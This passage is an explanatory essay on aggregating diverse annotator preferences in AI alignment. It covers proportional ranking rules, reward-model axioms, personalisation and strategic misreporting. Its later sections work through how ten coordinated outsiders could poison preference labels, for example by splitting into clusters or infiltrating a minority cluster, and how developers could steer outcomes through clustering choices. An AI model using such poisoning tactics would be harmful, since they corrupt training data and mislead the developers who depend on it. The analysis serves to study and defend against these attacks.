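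Proportionality may reduce average satisfaction only slightly. In ballots from US elections in California and Colorado, where voters decide many offices and measures at once, proportional approval voting (PAV) distributed wins more equally among voters than choosing the most popular option on each issue, and the average voter approved almost as many outcomes.

### Can one fixed rule be proportional?

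Baharav, Boehmer and colleagues (2026), in *The End Justifies the Mean*, ask whether a rule with no memory can also give each group its share. They consider linear ranking rules, which score an item by multiplying each of its features by a fixed weight and adding the results. Each type of voter has preferred weights. The goal is for a type that makes up 30% of voters to agree with the rule on at least 30% of pairs of items.

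Averaging the arrows does not give each group its share. If 70% of voters have one arrow and 30% have its exact opposite, the average points the majority's way, and the resulting rule never matches the minority's preferences. The researchers instead propose the angular mean, the direction that minimises the sum of squared angles to everyone's arrows. With the same two groups, it lies 54 degrees from the majority's arrow and 126 degrees from the minority's.

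When the differences between items are equally likely to point in any direction, two rules disagree on a fraction of pairs equal to the angle between them divided by 180 degrees, and agree on the rest. Here, agreement is 70% for the majority and 30% for the minority. The researchers proved that the angular mean is always close enough to every type's arrow to give that type at least its share.

The minority may gain little from its share. A direction 54 degrees from the disputed one puts more weight on a feature neither group cares about (0.81) than on the disputed feature (0.59). If the groups disagree about formality and the other feature is the number of commas, the rule in effect decides many of the pairs by counting commas instead of flipping a coin.

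The guarantee also holds only on average. No fixed linear rule can guarantee each type its share in every batch of items, though the shortfall shrinks as batches grow. Proportional Sequential Borda, a voting rule that reduces the weight of voters who have already got what they wanted, can meet every type's share in each batch when those shares are whole numbers of pairs.

The researchers compared the rules on data from the Moral Machine, a kidney allocation study and a food charity. People's weights were so similar that every rule did about equally well. To create more disagreement, the researchers kept only the two features on which people differed most. The table shows their results as the percentage of pairs on which each rule agreed with the worst-served person.

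| Rule | Food charity (19 people) | Kidneys (404) | Moral Machine (137) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary average | 10% | 0.1% | 0.3% |
| Angular mean | 15% | 0.8% | 1.4% |
| Borda | 9% | 2.7% | 3.3% |
| Proportional Sequential Borda | 30% | 19% | 22% |

The angular mean gave everyone their proportional share, but with 404 people, each share is only 0.25% of pairs. The theorem combines people's shares only if their weights are identical, so fifty annotators with slightly different weights count as fifty separate types, each with a tiny guarantee. Clustering therefore still matters. To give these annotators a combined guarantee, a developer would have to group them first and treat each cluster as a single type.

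### What linear reward models cannot satisfy

A reward model is often close to a linear rule, because its last step multiplies the features it has computed from a response by fixed weights. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) takes the features as given and examines whether fitting the weights satisfies two axioms. Pareto optimality requires the model to score one response above another if every annotator prefers the first. Pairwise majority consistency requires the model to follow the majority on every pair, if some linear reward can do so.

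They proved that fitting with the Bradley-Terry formula, or any similar method that minimises a convex loss, can violate both. Their example has three responses, with feature values (2, 1), (1, 1) and (0, 0), plus a near copy of each. A majority ranks them in that order and the rest rank them in reverse. Everyone prefers the copy of the third response to the original, because it has slightly less of the first feature, which the minority dislikes, and slightly more of the second, which the majority likes.

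The best fit for the three main responses puts positive weight on the first feature and none on the second, so the copy scores below the original even though everyone prefers the copy. Correcting this would worsen the fit on the larger contrasts, which contribute far more to the loss than a tiny difference between near copies.

Many projects clean their data by keeping only the majority's label for each pair, which restores majority consistency. But Ge and colleagues proved that every linear rule that uses only majority labels violates Pareto optimality in some cases. They propose filling a ranking from the top instead. Each place goes to the response with the most head-to-head wins among those that a linear reward could rank there without contradicting a unanimous preference. This rule satisfies both majority consistency and Pareto optimality, provided that a linear reward can represent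 each annotator's ranking.

Neither axiom gives a minority a share. Pareto optimality helps C only when A and B agree with C, and majority consistency requires the model to overrule C whenever a majority disagrees.

*Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* measures how much rewards must be adjusted to satisfy the axioms when no linear reward does. Suppose three responses have a single feature with values 0, 1 and 2. A linear reward can rank them in that order or in reverse, but never put the middle one first. Adding a bonus of 1.001 to the middle response puts it first. The method finds the smallest total of such adjustments that satisfies the axioms for the responses in the data.

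A developer can't calculate a bonus for a response that nobody has judged, so a deployed model can't use the adjustments. A second version therefore also penalises the linear part for each unanimous or majority preference it gets wrong. On 500 questions from the Habermas Machine, a project in which groups of five people ranked AI-written statements, its linear reward reversed 1.4% of these preferences, compared with 17.5% for a linear Bradley-Terry model. For unanimous preferences alone, the figures were 0.4% and 2.2%. The test used the same preferences that the method had fitted, so it doesn't show how either model would score new statements.

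More flexible rewards may not remove the problem. According to the paper, Hollender and Kraiczy proved in 2026 that rewards built from polynomials of limited degree can still violate both axioms.

### Where shares are the wrong goal

A proportional share makes little sense when a question has a correct answer. If 14% of annotators prefer a response with the wrong drug dose, a proportional lottery gives the wrong dose to 14% of the people who ask.

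A lottery is even less suitable for safety rules. Suppose 86% of annotators want the model to refuse a request for help with a dangerous weapon and 14% want it to comply. If the model complies 14% of the time, a user who asks ten times has a 78% chance of getting help at least once. One dangerous answer is enough, so the minority gets almost complete control. A minority that wants stricter rules has the opposite problem, because refusing 14% of the time protects hardly anyone.

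Gârbacea (2026), in *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, bases how much a model should adapt to a user on who bears the effects. The model should handle factual accuracy, safety-critical information and content that harms other people the same way for everyone. Tone, length, format and technical depth mostly affect the user, so the model can adapt them freely. Value-laden and sensitive topics fall in between, and Gârbacea would allow adaptation there only if users can see and change what the model has inferred about them.

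When something should be the same for everyone, the developer needs a single decision, and shares can at most determine how much say each group has in it. There is seldom a reason to divide responses by share on matters that mostly affect the user, such as using C's preferred style in 14% of responses when C's members could have it every time.

### A model for each user

Personalisation removes much of the conflict between clusters. In the example, routing raises C's reward from 0.13 to 0.50 without reducing anyone else's. Gârbacea argues that personalisation typically gives people with minority tastes better service, while those who agree with the majority lose nothing. She cites gains of 15% to 30% over non-personalised models on LaMP, a benchmark for personalisation.

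Personalisation is also less expensive than it might seem. Developers can store a user's preferences as an adapter, a small set of extra parameters added to a shared model. One system serves thousands of adapters from a single graphics processor. But most users supply too few comparisons to train their own reward model, so personalisation methods usually rely on shared reward components, which may again miss what is distinctive about C.

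Routing also has to identify the user's cluster. If misplaced members of C go to A's model, the system must place C's members correctly more than 40% of the time to serve them better than a model that always writes y. New users have no history, so they start with a default the developer chose for everyone.

Models don't learn every group equally well, either. *Group Alignment-Induced Sycophancy* (2026) trained models to answer as members of particular groups would. With the same training budget, all four base models improved more for Democrats than for Republicans, and more for women than for men. On questions where two groups' most common answers differ, a model trained for Democrats gave the Democrats' answer 29 percentage points more often than a model trained for a rival group did. For middle-income people, the difference was only 4 points, too small to distinguish from chance.

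Users may also be able to choose between companies. *Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition* (2026) treated demographic groups as users and existing language models as competing providers, and compared the groups' answers to survey questions with the models' answers. The fit improved as more models became available, but it remained better for some groups than for others. The models weren't competing for these users, so the test shows only how varied the existing options are.

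Gârbacea warns that a personalised system could use its knowledge of a user's values and weak points to persuade or exploit them. It could also reinforce what people already believe, satisfy their present tastes so well that they never reconsider them, and infer political views or health conditions from harmless-looking preferences. She argues that a single model for everyone carries the opposite risk, and cites a study in which heavy use of language models increased the number of essays that stayed neutral on a contested question by nearly 70%. She proposes personalising within fixed limits, letting users inspect and delete their profiles, and making sure they still encounter opposing views.

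Someone still has to set those limits for everybody, including users who would set them differently. Gârbacea proposes open deliberation whose results people can contest. C's members would make up 14% of the participants, and the deliberation would cover the questions on which routing can't give them a separate answer.

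## Who can manipulate the clusters?

A share of 14% protects cluster C only if annotators answer honestly and the clusters reflect their answers. Annotators can exaggerate, outsiders can pose as annotators, and a developer can define the clusters to produce a particular result.

### Why averages reward exaggeration

Suppose five annotators want answers of 50, 100, 150, 300 and 400 words, and the developer aims for the average, 200. The annotator who wants 400 can claim to want 1,400, which moves the average to 400. If the developer uses the median, 150, lying doesn't help this annotator, because any claim above 150 leaves the median where it is and a claim below 150 can only lower it.

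Annotators who compare responses can exaggerate a preference by picking the response they favor more often than they honestly would. With Bradley-Terry noise, C's members honestly pick z over x 62% of the time. If they picked it 90% of the time and exaggerated their other preferences to match, their fitted rewards would be more than four times as large, enough for z to win under population weights. Wojtowicz and colleagues proved that overstating the strength of a preference always benefits the annotator in a pooled model too, if labels are noisy and the training questions match those the model gets in use. The gain disappears if the developer counts only which response each annotator favors on each question.

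*Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* treats annotators as strategic once they understand the aggregation rule. Annotators can gain by lying about their rankings under pooled models too. In the three-cluster example, the pooled model puts y first when everyone is honest. If between 19 and 53 of cluster A's 56 members pretended to rank y last, their favourite, x, would win. If all 56 did, z would win, which is worse for A than y.

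Feffer, Heidari and Lipton (2023), in *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?*, studied a case in which each person reports an arrow whose direction shows how they weigh the features of an outcome. The developer averages the arrows, which all have the same fixed length, so nobody can exaggerate the strength of their preferences. Suppose there are two groups, everyone within a group agrees, and the minority has 30% of the people. If the two groups' arrows are at right angles, the groups disagree on half of all pairs of outcomes, and the minority prevails on 26% of those disputed pairs when everyone is honest. If the arrows are 150 degrees apart, it prevails on only 12.5%.

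In the right-angle case, the minority can raise its 26% to 28% by reporting an arrow that points further away from the majority's. But the majority has more weight, and if it responds by tilting its own arrow about 25 degrees away from the minority's, the average lands exactly on the majority's true preference and the majority wins every dispute. Feffer and colleagues show that this happens whenever the two groups' reports stop changing, though the reports may never stop changing when the groups are almost directly opposed. Feffer and colleagues also argue informally that group members don't need to conspire, as long as each person knows the direction of the average and the sizes of the groups.

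The angular mean that Baharav and colleagues propose would give an honest minority its full 30% here, but it is even easier to exploit. If the majority stayed honest, the minority could win about 60% of disputed pairs by reporting an arrow almost opposite to the majority's.

Taking the median separately for each feature removes an individual's incentive to lie, though a group can still gain by lying together. But a majority with 70% of the people holds the middle position on every feature, so it wins every dispute with the minority even when everyone is honest.

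### What strategyproofness costs

A method is strategyproof if no annotator can expect a better result by answering dishonestly, whatever the others do. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) shows that neither max-min training nor a method that maximises total reward is strategyproof.

Their max-min example has two annotators and two responses, each with two features, which we can call detail and warmth. The first response scores 1/2 on both features, and the second scores 3/4 on detail and 0 on warmth. One annotator values only detail, and the other values both features equally. Max-min chooses the first response, which is worth 1/2 to each annotator. If the first annotator pretends to dislike warmth as much as they like detail, the first response appears to be worth 0 to them, and max-min switches to the second. The lying annotator's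 reward rises to 3/4, and the other's falls to 3/8.

Under the total-reward method, one lying annotator can do almost unlimited damage. In the example, everyone else strongly prefers one response, while the liar benefits slightly from another, which also has a lot of some feature that nobody cares about. By pretending to care intensely about that feature, the liar makes the second response win.

Preventing all such lies can greatly reduce the total reward. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that, with k annotators, any strategyproof method sometimes achieves no more than 1/k of the best possible total. The proof uses the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, under which a strategyproof voting rule with at least three possible winners must always follow one particular voter, the dictator. Under a later extension of the theorem, strategyproof rules that involve chance must be lotteries over such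 dictators and over votes between two fixed options. Suppose each of 100 annotators has a different favourite, worthless to everyone else, and all of them like a shared second choice almost as much. Following the favourite of a randomly drawn annotator satisfies only that person. The shared choice would nearly satisfy all 100, but a rule designed to find it would give people a reason to lie.

This is a worst case. Wojtowicz and colleagues calculated how much of the attainable benefit is lost by following a randomly drawn annotator, using data on kidney allocation, food donation, trolley problems and language model responses. The loss was limited, and it was smaller where majorities were larger.

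Kleine Buening and colleagues also propose a method that is almost strategyproof:

1. Fit a separate set of feature weights to each annotator's choices, along with a range of uncertainty.
2. Take the median weight for each feature.
3. Choose the policy that does best under the least favourable medians within those ranges.

The most anyone can gain by lying is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of comparisons per annotator, so quadrupling the comparisons halves this maximum. The analysis assumes that the developer knows the relevant features and that the policy can adjust each one independently, although in real responses more detail usually means more length.

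The method also aims to maximise average reward, and its guarantee relies on the median approaching the average as more annotators join. This happens when preferences are spread symmetrically, but not when a minority feels strongly. If 86% of annotators give a feature a weight of 1 and 14% give it −10, the average is −0.54, but the median is 1 however many annotators there are. The protection against lying therefore comes partly from ignoring groups like C.

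### Ten hostile annotators

Outsiders may join an annotation project to promote a product or a cause. *Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment* (2025) argues that the most realistic attacker is an annotator who can change only their own labels, not the prompts or responses. Such outsiders can promote only content that already appears in the model's responses.

Suppose 90 honest annotators belong to A (50), B (27) and C (13), with the same rewards as before. Ten outsiders want the model to write a fourth response, w, that is worth 0.1 to everyone else. They answer as if w were worth 1 to them and the other responses were worth 0. The developer keeps all rewards between 0 and 1.

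| Rule | Without the outsiders | Outsiders form one cluster | Outsiders form two clusters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Population weights | x | x | x |
| Equal weights | y | y | w |
| Max-min | z | w | w |

With population weights, w scores 0.19, far below x's 0.61. The outsiders could still change the result of a close contest, since y would win if they backed it instead of w. Without the limit on rewards, they could also make w win by choosing it every time, since w would win once their fitted rewards were a little over five times as large.

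When clusters are weighted equally, the ten outsiders have a quarter of the total weight as a single cluster, and w loses to y by 0.33 to 0.43. If they split into two clusters, their share rises to 40% and w wins by 0.46 to 0.34. They could cause the split by agreeing to answer some unrelated prompts differently from each other, so that the algorithm separates them.

Max-min chooses w, the response they want, because every other response leaves their cluster with nothing. If the policy can mix responses, max-min has it produce w 36% of the time and z the rest. Minimax regret and the population-weighted Nash product would also choose w if the model had to pick a single response. These rules do the most for a small group with strong preferences, and they treat the group the same way whether it is sincere or pretending.

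Clustering algorithms make this kind of attack easier because people who coordinate can give unusually consistent answers and make them as distinctive as they like. In the earlier k-means example, sets of five people with views far from everyone else's each got their own centre, while 80 others shared one. A minimum cluster size of 11 would stop the ten outsiders from forming a cluster, but adding three accounts would make their group as large as C.

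They could also infiltrate C by answering as its members do on most prompts. They would then make up 10 of its 23 members and could win the cluster's vote on any prompt where two honest members agreed with them. If the clusters were weighted equally, they would control a third of the total weight on that prompt.

A proportional lottery would produce w about 10% of the time. Kim and colleagues' method has a looser guarantee, which caps a group of ten at 55% of the outputs.

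### What the developer can choose

A developer can change the outcome without false accounts by changing only the number of clusters, k. Suppose each cluster's reward is the average of its members' rewards. In the three-cluster example, setting k to 2 puts B and C in the same cluster.

| k | Population weights | Equal weights | Max-min |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | x | x | x |
| 2 | x | y | y |
| 3 | x | y | z |

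A developer who publicly commits to max-min can therefore still choose any of the three responses by choosing k. The developer can reasonably defend each value of k. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* points out that small clusters may have too little data and large ones may hide differences between subgroups.

Choosing which features to sort by gives the developer similar freedom. If the developer sorts people by a trait unrelated to their preferences, every cluster has roughly the same average rewards as the whole pool, and even max-min selects x. The developer could accurately describe this as protecting the worst-served demographic group.

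A minimum cluster size of 15 excludes cluster C, which has 14 members. If the developer drops those members, max-min selects y instead of z. Lowering the minimum to 14 restores z.

B and C disagree only about y and z, so if nobody compares those two responses, no algorithm can separate C from B. The developer can also decide whose answers count. Removing inconsistent annotators, a seemingly routine cleaning step, changed the majority's verdict on nearly a fifth of prompts in the harm ratings that Ghafouri and colleagues examined.

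Outsiders can't check these choices if the developer publishes only the finished model. Even publishing the comparisons may not be enough. Anthropic's public helpful-and-harmless data, for example, omits annotator IDs, so nobody outside the company can rebuild the clusters from it. Wojtowicz and colleagues note that choices about weights and limits on harm concentrate power in whoever makes them. They add that ordinary RLHF already sets weights implicitly through who is in the labelling pool, and they leave open who should make these choices.

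### Safeguards and their limits

The simplest safeguard is for the developer to fix the method in a written plan before seeing any results. The plan should specify the features used for clustering, the rule for choosing the number of clusters (k), the minimum cluster size, what happens to annotators in clusters below that size, how responses are sampled, and the grounds for excluding annotators. An outside body could hold a dated copy. The plan should also disclose earlier runs, because a developer who has run a pilot study may already know which choices favour which results.

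Developers can also report the outcome for several values of k, as in the table above. If the same response wins every time, the choice of k hardly matters. If the winner changes, readers can ask why the developer chose a particular k. The same check works for minimum cluster sizes and features, although nobody can try every set of features.

When the rule is public, annotators can exploit it. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* therefore argues that platforms must choose incentives, sampling and aggregation rules that hold up against manipulation. Random dictatorship is one such rule. Wojtowicz and colleagues show that under random dictatorship, answering honestly is still the best strategy even for people who don't know their weight, provided the weights don't depend on the answers.

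Clustering by choices can break that condition. When clusters have equal weights, each person counts for more in a smaller cluster, so some of A's members could gain influence by answering like C on prompts they don't care about. Sorting people by a questionnaire doesn't solve this problem, since they can lie about their traits too. Population weights avoid it because a person has the same weight in any cluster.

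### Duplicate responses and duplicate annotators

Adding a second copy of a cluster doesn't change the result under max-min or minimax regret, but the data can also contain several near-identical versions of a response. In the three-cluster example, including three versions of x, three of y and one of z is enough to change the pooled model's winner from y to x.

Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025), in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, call near-duplicate responses approximate clones. They define a method as robust if adding a response very similar to an existing one gives the two nearly equal rewards and barely changes the rewards of other responses. They prove that the standard way of fitting a reward model is not robust in this sense. Merging exact copies before training is easy but doesn't help with near-duplicates, which may differ by a synonym or a small change in grammar.

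Procaccia and colleagues' solution weights each response by the share of the space of possible responses that lies closer to it than to any other response in the data. In one example, responses at three corners of a square have weights of 37.5%, 25% and 37.5%. Adding a near-duplicate beside the third response leaves the first two with 34% and 24%, while the third and its near-duplicate share the remaining 42%. Each comparison counts in proportion to the product of the two responses' weights. They prove that this method is robust if annotators' rewards change gradually between similar responses.

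Procaccia and colleagues tested it on the prompt "Describe Paris". GPT-4o-mini wrote the descriptions and simulated three types of annotator, who cared to different degrees about food, art and romance. Adding near-duplicates changed the standard model's highest-scoring topic from romance to art, but hardly affected the weighted model. The test used one prompt and no human annotators, and the researchers say it doesn't show how common the problem is in practice.

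Halpern and colleagues caution that the developer still has to choose a measure of similarity. A measure based on meaning might treat a blunt refusal and a polite one as near-duplicates, although some annotators care a great deal about the difference.

Clone-robust training does not protect against duplicate annotators. Ten accounts that all vote for w still add ten votes to every comparison, however the developer weights the responses. Reducing the weight of similar annotators would be a mistake, because A's 56 members agree with one another but are still 56 people. It would amount to giving clusters equal weight, which would help the ten outsiders. The developer instead has to check that each account belongs to a different person, which can't be done from the labels alone.
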